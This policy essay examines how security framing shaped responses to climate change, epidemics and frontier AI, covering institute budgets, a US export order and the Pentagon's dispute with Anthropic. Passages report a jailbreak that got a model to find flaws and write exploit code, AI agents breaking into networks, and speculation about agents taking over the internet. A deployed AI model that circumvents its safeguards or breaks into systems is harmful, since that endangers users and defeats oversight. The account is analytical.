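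Explicit security arguments can raise support in one group while lowering it in another. In *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) asked people in six European countries to judge identical policies, described either as limiting climate change or as securing energy supplies. Average support was about the same under both descriptions, but the effect of the framing depended strongly on which crisis people considered most important. In an American experiment reported in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, an argument about dependence on foreign energy made Republicans more favourable and Democrats less so. A politician who switches to security language may therefore gain some supporters and lose others.

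Such experiments cannot show whether years of alarm wear people out, because participants read a short text and answer questions soon afterwards. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) notes that long exposure to words like "emergency" might build support or make some people disengage. The experiments also changed a word or an argument in a text, so they did not test what happens when a president asks for new powers on television.

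### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, objects to declaring climate emergencies mainly because of their deadlines. After a UN scientific report in 2018, many campaigners said the world had twelve years left to act. Hulme argues that climate change has no single date after which everything is lost, and no moment when the emergency ends. A deadline can distract from other goals, such as reducing poverty, and make risky technologies seem unavoidable. If the date passes and life goes on, some people will decide the warning was false, and others that it is too late to act.

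Activists reply that delay does close off options, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and each year's emissions add to the total. They see a deadline as a way to hold politicians to promises that would otherwise be left to their successors. Many also deny that an emergency requires less democracy. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, demanded a citizens' assembly on climate policy as well as an emergency declaration.

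The local declarations support the activists' argument about democracy. Hulme's worry about deadlines remains unresolved. Many British councils set 2030 as their target for carbon neutrality, so researchers will soon be able to see how residents react if their council misses it.

### Fewer producers and a military prize

AI and climate change both threaten people far from where the danger starts, and either can cause harm without an enemy who intends it. Emissions come from billions of ordinary decisions, and a dangerous AI system could likewise result from many separate choices by researchers, investors, managers and customers.

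But to cut emissions, a government has to change how people travel, heat their homes and grow food, whereas a rule about training frontier models would directly affect only the few companies that build them. Governments' failure to take drastic measures on climate is therefore weak evidence that they could not take them on AI.

AI also changes much faster. Fourteen years passed between the Security Council's first climate debate and the vetoed resolution, while Amodei's warning of September 2026 set a timeframe of six to twelve months. This makes Hulme's objection more pressing for AI. If no group of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, critics will call the warning a false alarm, even if better safeguards prevented the disaster. Speakers can reduce this problem by saying in advance what they expect to happen without new safeguards and what would change their minds.

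The largest difference is that armed forces and intelligence agencies want more capable AI, whereas no army wants more carbon dioxide in the air for its own sake. The American officers could therefore recommend lower emissions without giving up a weapon. Even so, security institutions found it easier to prepare for the consequences of climate change than to reduce its cause. With AI they have a further reason not to reduce the cause, and an agency that adds AI to its list of threats may respond by acquiring more of it.

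Almost the same dispute over who should decide arises with AI. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and each country can veto a Security Council resolution. A country without such companies could suffer from an AI disaster and have no more say than the Pacific islands had over emissions. It might reasonably prefer a slower body in which it has a vote.

The experiments on wording are a less reliable guide. People had heard about climate change for decades before researchers tested the word "emergency" on them, and many had already made up their minds. Opinions about AI are probably less settled, so wording could affect them more, in either direction.

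## What does the securitization of global health show?

The Security Council had already passed several resolutions on disease by 2021, when it failed to pass one on climate change. Governments have also responded to epidemics with soldiers, curfews and closed borders, which are much closer to the exceptional measures the theory describes than anything they have done about emissions. But epidemics kill people whether or not anyone calls them a security threat, so separating the effects of the label from those of the disease takes some care.

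### AIDS and African armies

In January 2000, US Vice President Al Gore chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AIDS and called the epidemic, which had already killed more than ten million people, a security crisis. The security argument was mainly about soldiers. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham, 2019) cites reports of infection rates as high as 50 per cent in some African forces. An army with that many sick soldiers might be unable to fight, and a state that was also losing its teachers and officials might collapse.

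The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308*, adopted in July 2000, was more cautious and, in the theory's terms, followed risk logic. It says that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Its measures mostly concern peacekeepers, for whom the Council wanted prevention training and voluntary, confidential testing. The Council did not find that AIDS threatened international peace, the finding it needs before it can impose sanctions or authorize force.

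Many scholars nevertheless treat the resolution as the moment when AIDS became securitized. Rushton doubts this because UN bodies did not come to discuss the disease mainly in terms of security. He and Colin McInnes later described the success as partial, since only some audiences accepted the claim. They also argued, in Wenham's summary, that an audience would accept the claim only if there was some real risk behind it. If so, better evidence could weaken the claim.

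*AIDS, security and the military in Africa* (Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae, 2006) examined four common beliefs about AIDS and African armies and concluded that all four needed substantial revision. Soldiers, for example, did not necessarily have higher HIV rates than civilians. A larger research programme followed, with 29 studies and partners in 17 countries (UNAIDS, *AIDS and security*, 2009). De Waal's synthesis of its findings, *Reframing governance, security and conflict in the light of HIV/AIDS* (2010), reports that in mature epidemics soldiers were infected at about the same rate as their civilian peers. Forced Migration Review's *HIV/AIDS, security and conflict* adds that the more alarmist links between AIDS and state security were "not borne out", though the disease still threatened the ability of armies and police forces to operate.

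The warnings may have helped prevent the collapse they described, since drug treatment later kept many soldiers and officials alive. But treatment cannot explain why people had overestimated infection rates.

### How much of the money came from the label?

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad. The resulting programme, PEPFAR, has spent more than $100 billion, and American officials credit it with saving about 25 million lives. Annual spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose from under $2 billion at the start of the 2000s to more than $15 billion at the end of the decade.

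Feldbaum's thesis, *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, found clear benefits where policymakers framed AIDS as a direct threat to national security and gave it priority, as in Uganda and Thailand early in the epidemic. This is good evidence that combining the framing with priority can work, but a government that gives a disease priority may get results without framing it as a security threat.

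PEPFAR had other causes too. Bush presented it to Congress as "a work of mercy", and evangelical Christians and AIDS campaigners supported it. The price of a year's treatment had also fallen from more than $10,000 to about $350, which made treating millions of people affordable. The security argument helped bring AIDS to presidents' attention and probably won some votes, but nobody can say how much of the funding it accounts for.

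Other diseases received much less money. Diarrhoeal diseases killed more than a million people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2004, and better sanitation would have prevented many of those deaths. Between 2004 and 2006 governments spent $1.5 billion on sanitation, a tenth of what they spent on HIV/AIDS. AIDS killed more people in the region, but not ten times as many. The spending on AIDS did not necessarily take money from sanitation, because without the alarm about AIDS much of the extra money might never have gone to health.

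### Elbe's dilemma

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits of framing the disease as a security threat against the dangers. He accepted that security language could bring attention and resources to a disease that governments had neglected. But he warned that responsibility might pass from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Donors might help only where their own interests were at stake. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first, because a state's security depends on them most. Portraying the disease as an overwhelming threat might also add to the stigma that campaigners were trying to remove.

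Some of what Elbe feared did happen inside armies, where de Waal found that HIV policies put command and operational effectiveness ahead of individual rights. Outside the military, Elbe's fears mostly did not come true. PEPFAR mostly paid to treat civilians, often through clinics and charities. The United States did bar most foreigners with HIV from entering the country until 2010, but that rule dated from 1987, so the security framing of 2000 cannot have caused it.

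The danger that aid would depend on donors' interests is harder to judge. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, interrupting treatment funded by PEPFAR. But Bush had presented PEPFAR mainly as charity, and this framing did not protect it either.

Reserving security language for diseases that spread fast could avoid the dilemma, but Selgelid and Enemark point out in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* that this would exclude AIDS, one of the deadliest epidemics in history.

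### Indonesia stops sending its viruses

The next alarm was over H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed very few people, but more than half of those known to have caught it. Health officials feared that it would start to spread easily between humans. In 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. Rich countries stockpiled antiviral drugs and signed contracts for vaccines, though the world's factories could not have made enough for everyone.

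Vaccine makers need recent samples of the virus. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) had run a network for countries to send flu samples, free of charge, to a few specialist laboratories. Indonesia, which by then had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped taking part around the start of 2007. Its officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that her country gave the virus away and would then have to buy the vaccine at a price it could not afford, if any was left. She also suspected that the United States might use the samples to make weapons.

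American critics accused her of putting the world at risk. They had a point, because without samples scientists might miss a dangerous mutation, and Indonesians would probably be among its first victims. But her prediction about vaccines was sound. When a different flu strain caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries already had contracts for most of the early vaccine, and the doses they donated generally reached poorer countries after the pandemic had peaked.

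In 2011, WHO members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples promptly, and the companies that use the network pay about half of its running costs. Companies also sign contracts to share the benefits, in which a vaccine maker might promise to donate a tenth of what it produces in a pandemic and sell another tenth to the WHO at an affordable price. This is a modest share for the countries where most people live, but more than they had before Indonesia refused to share its samples.

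Elbe later argued that the security framing helped cause the dispute. The rush to stockpile showed poorer countries that they would lose out and made the samples valuable enough to bargain with.

The effect of security language is easier to judge for bird flu than for AIDS because H5N1 had killed only about 250 people worldwide by the end of 2008. Those deaths alone cannot explain billions of dollars of spending or a four-year diplomatic dispute, so both must have come from what people expected. But health officials could have feared a pandemic without any security language, and poorer countries had already complained for years that foreign companies profited from their plants and other biological resources. The security label probably sharpened the dispute, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

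### Soldiers against Ebola

In September 2014 the UN Security Council went further on Ebola than it had on AIDS. Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and cases were doubling every three weeks. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177* (2014) records that the Council unanimously determined the outbreak to be "a threat to international peace and security". The resolution had 130 co-sponsors, more than any before it. The Global Observatory noted that there had been more than 17,000 cases and 6,000 deaths by early December.

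The Council used this strong language partly to argue against exceptional measures. Several governments had closed their borders to the affected countries, and some airlines had stopped flying there. The resolution called on them to lift such restrictions, because isolation made it harder to bring in doctors and supplies. National governments had already imposed some of the harshest measures. In August, Liberian soldiers had sealed off a poor district of the capital, and a 15-year-old boy died after they fired on protesters.

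Troops from the United States, Britain, France, China and other countries then built treatment centres, trained health workers and helped organize contact tracing. Wenham writes that many people saw the foreign armies as pivotal in ending the outbreak.

President Obama announced the largest deployment two days before the resolution, so the resolution did not cause it. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that usually avoids involvement with armies, had asked for military medical teams at the start of the month. Some of the troops made little difference. American soldiers built 11 treatment units in Liberia, but *The New York Times* reported that these treated only 28 Ebola patients in total, because infections had begun to fall before the units opened. British troops reached Sierra Leone while cases there were still rising, so they may have achieved more.

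Wenham also reports that local and national health services moved resources to Ebola during the response, and that childhood vaccination and care for mothers suffered. Sochas, Channon and Nam, whose study she cites, estimated that reduced use of health services led to at least 3,600 additional maternal and newborn deaths and stillbirths in Sierra Leone, where Ebola itself killed about 4,000 people. But patients also stayed away from clinics because they feared infection, and many nurses and doctors died. A purely civilian emergency response would have moved staff to Ebola too. The additional deaths are therefore evidence of what an epidemic does to a weak health system, but only weak evidence about the effects of the security label.

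### When every illness becomes a threat

Wenham does not want to abandon health security. The United States provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola in West Africa and $1.1 billion for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can harm unborn children. She also doubts that governments would have built the present system of cooperation on outbreaks if they had not treated outbreaks as security matters.

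But Wenham thinks people now use the label for too much. Writers have applied it to mental health, salty school lunches and even Brexit, and the health policy scholar Gavin Yamey joked that toenail fungus would be next. Wæver had the same worry about security in general. Wenham fears audiences will tire and fail to respond to the next catastrophic outbreak. Her example is the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, which WHO's expert committee took four meetings to recognize as an international emergency. Fatigue is a possible explanation, but she acknowledges that the two Ebola outbreaks differed greatly in scale and context.

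Wenham also worries that soldiers have become a routine part of public health. Brazil's government declared "war on the mosquito" and sent 60 per cent of its armed forces to fight Zika. The campaign reduced mosquito numbers and therefore dengue, which arguably does more harm than Zika. But it did not fix the poor housing and water supply that let mosquitoes breed, so she expects the problem to return.

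Soldiers can also make health workers look like combatants. Attackers in Congo burned Ebola treatment units and killed staff, but the region was already at war, so the security label can hardly explain all the violence. The link is clearer in Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake vaccination drive to look for Osama bin Laden. This gave militants a reason to suspect real vaccinators, and when soldiers came to protect polio teams, attackers targeted the soldiers too.

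Wenham proposes keeping the term "global health emergency" for the largest events and using milder terms for the rest. This would help only if officials avoided using the strongest term for smaller events, even though it brings the most money.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 killed millions of people, far more than Ebola, yet the UN Security Council took until July 2020 to pass a resolution on it, partly because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. Governments acted without waiting for the Council. Almost every country restricted travel across its borders, and Hungary's parliament allowed the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, to rule by decree without a fixed end date. The parliament withdrew that power in June but also made it easier to declare a similar emergency again.

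The virus alone would have changed much of daily life. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare neighbouring parts of the United States that had different rules in the spring of 2020. Visits to businesses fell by about 60 per cent, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people stayed at home because they feared catching the disease. The study did not measure the effect of speeches that described the pandemic as a war. Those speeches may have added to the fear.

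Some measures are much harder to explain as responses to the virus. From March 2020 to May 2023, American officials used a 1944 public health law to expel people at the Mexican border more than two million times without hearing their claims for asylum, although the country had reopened to vaccinated tourists in November 2021. One can therefore judge particular Covid-19 measures by asking whether a government applied the same rule to everyone who posed the same medical risk. This test cannot settle whether the response as a whole was justified, and comparing countries doesn't either, because those that chose different language also differed in wealth, the age of their populations and much else.

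Vaccines showed both the benefits and the harms of the security approach. The American health and defence departments jointly ran a programme that spent more than $10 billion, and the first vaccines were ready within a year. But by November 2020 rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved about half the doses that the leading manufacturers expected to make. India, a major producer, held back exports in 2021 when its own epidemic worsened.

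Countries also learned that sharing information could hurt them. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new variant, Omicron, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the country was being punished for good science. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they postponed the terms for exchanging pathogen samples for vaccines to a later annex.

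### Would countries share bad news about AI?

At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei asked for an international system for reporting serious AI incidents. Such a system could run into the same problems as global health, where Indonesia stopped sharing because it expected others to take the benefit, and South Africa found that an honest report could bring a penalty.

Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's records in a country with no AI industry. The hospital's logs could help the American company that built the agent fix it. If the company then offers the safer version first to customers in richer countries, the country's government may wonder why it should report the next incident. Test results could cause similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, but if British hospitals were not among the "trusted partners" who receive a model early under Executive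 Order 14409, British ministers might reasonably ask what Britain was getting in return.

The flu framework suggests promising those who report that they will get repairs and early warnings as soon as anyone else. South Africa's experience suggests also promising that a prompt report will not by itself lead other countries to ban the reporter's products. The second promise is harder to keep, because a ban is sometimes the right response.

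Intelligence agencies make trust harder. A report on how a model broke into a network may describe a flaw that an agency would like to keep for spying, as the NSA did with a flaw in Windows. If one government exploited incident reports this way, others might suspect the whole system, as Pakistani militants came to suspect vaccinators.

The comparison with viruses has limits. Indonesia could not control all access to H5N1, because birds carried related strains across borders. But the full record of an AI incident may exist only on the developer's computers, so a company or government that withholds it can keep others from learning much about the incident. Another institute can, however, repeat tests of a publicly available model.

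The suppliers also differ. Indonesia had the virus but little capacity to make a vaccine, whereas most of what the world needs to know about frontier models is in the United States and China, which also expect to profit from those models. They would withhold information mainly to protect their competitive position rather than because they thought sharing it was unfair.

The most important difference between AI and a pandemic is that states may want what makes AI dangerous. During the pandemic, governments competed for masks and vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak, but none wanted a more infectious virus among its own people. Each vaccination abroad also gave people at home a little protection. With AI, by contrast, a laboratory that explains how its agent escaped may also reveal how capable the agent is, which would be useful to a rival.

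## What has security framing brought AI policy?

Supporters of security framing say it brings money, speeds up decisions and wins over politicians who dislike regulation. In global health, it was hard to tell how much of the money was due to the security label rather than the disease itself. AI allows a slightly better comparison, because Britain and the United States renamed their AI testing institutes on known dates and both publish budgets.

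### Budgets before and after the new names

Britain began funding its AI institute well before anyone called it a security body. In April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Four months later, the government's Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

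Yearly figures from DSIT (2025), the government department that runs the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest that the institute's new name did not bring it more money. The institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and would get £60 million a year until 2030, a cut of 9 per cent before inflation but enough to "maintain current operations". Over the same years, the department planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, by about 13 per cent.

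The American centre's annual funding did not change after officials dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed again, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brings its latest budget to about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to have much more money. The loan dates from before officials dropped "safety".

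| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Under the old name | £100 million to start, from 2023 | $10 million in 2024 |
| Under the new name | £66 million in 2025/26 | $10 million in 2026, plus about $5 million of the loan |
| Plans made before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 | £60 million a year to 2030 | $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Proposals made afterwards | A further £120 million | $20 million a year in a House bill |

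The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put the funding gap at about eight to one, presumably because it left out a loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Even with that budget, its spending on computing would equal only 8 per cent of its spending on staff and overheads.

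President Trump revoked Biden's AI policies in his first week back in office, and the US AI Safety Institute's name made it an obvious target. It survived with a new name and a list of national security tasks, and keeping the same budget can be counted as a success in those circumstances. Perhaps it would have survived anyway, but its defenders had reason to think that describing its work as national security helped.

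They can also point to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which asks for $73 million for the agency's AI work, up from $56 million, and for 34 positions on top of the existing 93. AI was the only programme that NIST proposed to expand, in a budget that would cut the agency's total by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects that Congress had added. CAISI's share includes money to test Chinese models. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos, so alarm about Mythos cannot explain it, though concern about China may. But the same document would cut NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy from $88 million to $85 million, so a connection with security was evidently not enough to protect a programme.

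Both governments spend far more on building and using AI than on testing it. UK Research and Innovation has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the US administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its 2027 defence plans. That is about 3,000 times CAISI's budget. Even if security framing deserves some credit for money spent on AI, most of that money does nothing to make frontier models safer.

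### From warning to action

Security talk about AI was already prominent in early 2025. A group that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had just published *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicting that great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht pointed out that the American government was doing little in response to such concerns. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. Trump's presentation of Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, was an ideal occasion to describe AI as a strategic weapon, but he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses.

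Policy over the rest of the year supported Leicht's argument. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, lists the administration's actions. The January order told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In July, the administration promised in its AI Action Plan to get rid of "red tape and onerous regulation", and in December another order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The July plan did recommend a long list of evaluations for CAISI to carry out, but it didn't require or fund them.

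Then Anthropic announced Mythos. Within days, the White House had set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of banks. The president signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after the announcement. On 25 June, a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by early August.

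The response was fast for Washington, but disorganized. IFP complains that the government was "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warnings about AI and cyberattacks. The agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after the announcement. IFP is arguing for a bigger CAISI, so it has an incentive to stress the disorder, but the dates support its account. The government made few preparations during a year of warnings, then issued an executive order in response to a single model.

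### Who has security language won over?

Many people agree that AI is dangerous when pollsters ask them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from July 2023, in which 70 per cent agreed with the extinction statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent did. Each group read only one wording, so neither survey shows whether a different description would have gained more support. Respondents can also call something a global priority without having to give anything up for it.

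*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to compare how risky people think AI is with how strictly they want governments to regulate it. This comparison can't show whether seeing AI as risky leads people to want stricter regulation, since people who already want strict rules may be more willing to call AI risky.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but respondents were still much more concerned about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that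 extinction is the most alarming thing one can say about AI. However, the experiments measured concern, and a worried voter may still dislike a particular law.

A direct test would describe the same law differently to comparable groups, as protection against extinction, foreign attack or everyday fraud, and then ask whether they support it. It should also record people's views beforehand. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, records prior views on seven-point scales, including whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether it requires regulation. People who already strongly agree that AI requires regulation cannot report stronger agreement on this scale.

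The average effect of security arguments might matter less than their effect on each party. If they divide the parties over AI as they did in the American climate experiment, they would look useless in a national average but still help someone who needs Republican votes.

Republicans in Congress, at least, have been receptive. The House committee voted unanimously for the CAISI bill. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount. Obernolte withdrew the funding amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right figure, while Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million. The day after the vote, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test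 results. One of them, Michael Kratsios, told the House in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

Security framing has not won enough support for every AI bill. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also drafted the Great American AI Act, a much larger bill that would have made frontier AI companies hire licensed auditors. Members who had agreed on a small testing centre disagreed about who should regulate AI. A discussion draft would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, and the bill stalled.

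### Did the words or the models move governments?

A period when officials changed their language but the models stayed the same would isolate the effect of the language. The closest example is 2025, the year of both renamings, when the models improved without a public shock. If the new language were powerful by itself, budgets should have risen, but the British plan fell slightly and the American appropriation did not change. The main counterevidence is the modest American request for 2027.

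Britain is a better example of the reverse case, because its institute kept the same name and much the same mission from February 2025 onwards while the models became far more dangerous. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that this evaluation had made other countries keen to work with the institute. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public that summer. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, half the size of its four-year settlement.

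AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to those incidents and to flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a widely used programming language. On 22 October, governments and companies had shut down websites because of the flaws. Two days is too short to plan a budget, so the flaws probably explain the headlines better than they explain the amount of funding. The summer's incidents are a more likely cause of the funding. Lobbying may also have helped, since techUK, an industry body, says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more money for the institute.

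These comparisons favour capability as the explanation for when governments acted, but less so for what they did. Britain and the United States were dealing with the same models, yet the American order covers only hacking, while the British package also put £165 million into biological threats and £10 million a year into understanding how AI will change jobs. A model's ability to break into computers does not determine which ministry takes charge or which of its other abilities officials examine.

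Test results apparently had little influence on the American response either. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Someone had to persuade those officials that the model was a security problem, and the words they chose could well have mattered.

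Leicht had already thought in 2025 that the political obstacles to securitization were real but that an external shock could overcome them. Security advocates might add that their earlier warnings helped officials recognise the shock. That is plausible, but Mythos is a single case, so there is no way to check how the same officials would have reacted without the warnings.

### What did a hostile administration accept?

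Leicht also explained why advocates of AI safety might turn to security language under Trump. Few Republicans wanted to regulate a commercial technology, but more of them might agree to make a strategic one safe and reliable. Leicht opposed this strategy, but it seemed to work in 2026. The Trump administration, which had spent its first year removing AI rules, adopted a procedure for testing models before release. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) calls this a "notable shift" from the government's previous, nearly hands-off approach. Trump, who calls the fear of AI a hoax, probably would not have signed the same document as a measure against extinction or algorithmic bias.

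One could object that what he signed does little, because the review is voluntary and concerns only hacking. A model that helped someone make a pathogen, or that discriminated against job applicants, could easily pass.

The first half of that objection is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-5.6 launch showed that a voluntary review is hard to decline when officials can also use export controls. But the order is indeed narrow, and export controls do not widen the tests.

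How much security framing achieved also depends on the starting point. The June 2026 order was a small gain at best over 2024, when Biden's reporting duty was still in force, but a considerable one over December 2025, when the administration was preparing to fight state AI laws in court. The second comparison is fairer to the advocates because they had to work with the president in office, though much of the gain was due to Mythos.

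A later president could withdraw the order as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's, but CAISI would be harder to abolish if the House bill became law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year the centre could continue much as it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The companies it tests would still have no legal duty to act on what it finds.

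## What has security framing cost AI policy?

CAISI only tests models, but in June 2026 its parent agency, the Commerce Department, used a private letter to take one off the market within hours on national security grounds. Critics of security framing see exceptional measures like this as its most obvious drawback. They also object to secrecy, to a nationalism that makes caution look disloyal, and to the neglect of problems that officials don't classify as security issues.

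### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems, and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model unless it obtained a licence. The order applied in the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

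According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. The officials were worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive.

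The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In the government's case, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

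Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he used an "is informed" letter, which allows the department to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although his order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

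It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One former Commerce Department adviser, quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that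 it might not restrict chatbot access. Anthropic shut down the service worldwide to comply, which was unnecessary if he was right.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

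Very few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which no longer publishes its assessments.

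The only detailed tests the public has seen are Anthropic's. The company reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including a small model of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Lutnick was denying foreigners a capability they could already get from China. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's favourable opinion of its safeguards.

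No judge ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court.

### A supplier that the Pentagon called a risk

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the government for months because Amodei wanted limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the Defense Department did not accept them. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk". Officials normally reserve such labels for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

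The department relied on two legal rules, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. Anthropic won in California in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

Anthropic lost in a federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest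 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it for Pentagon work. Other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

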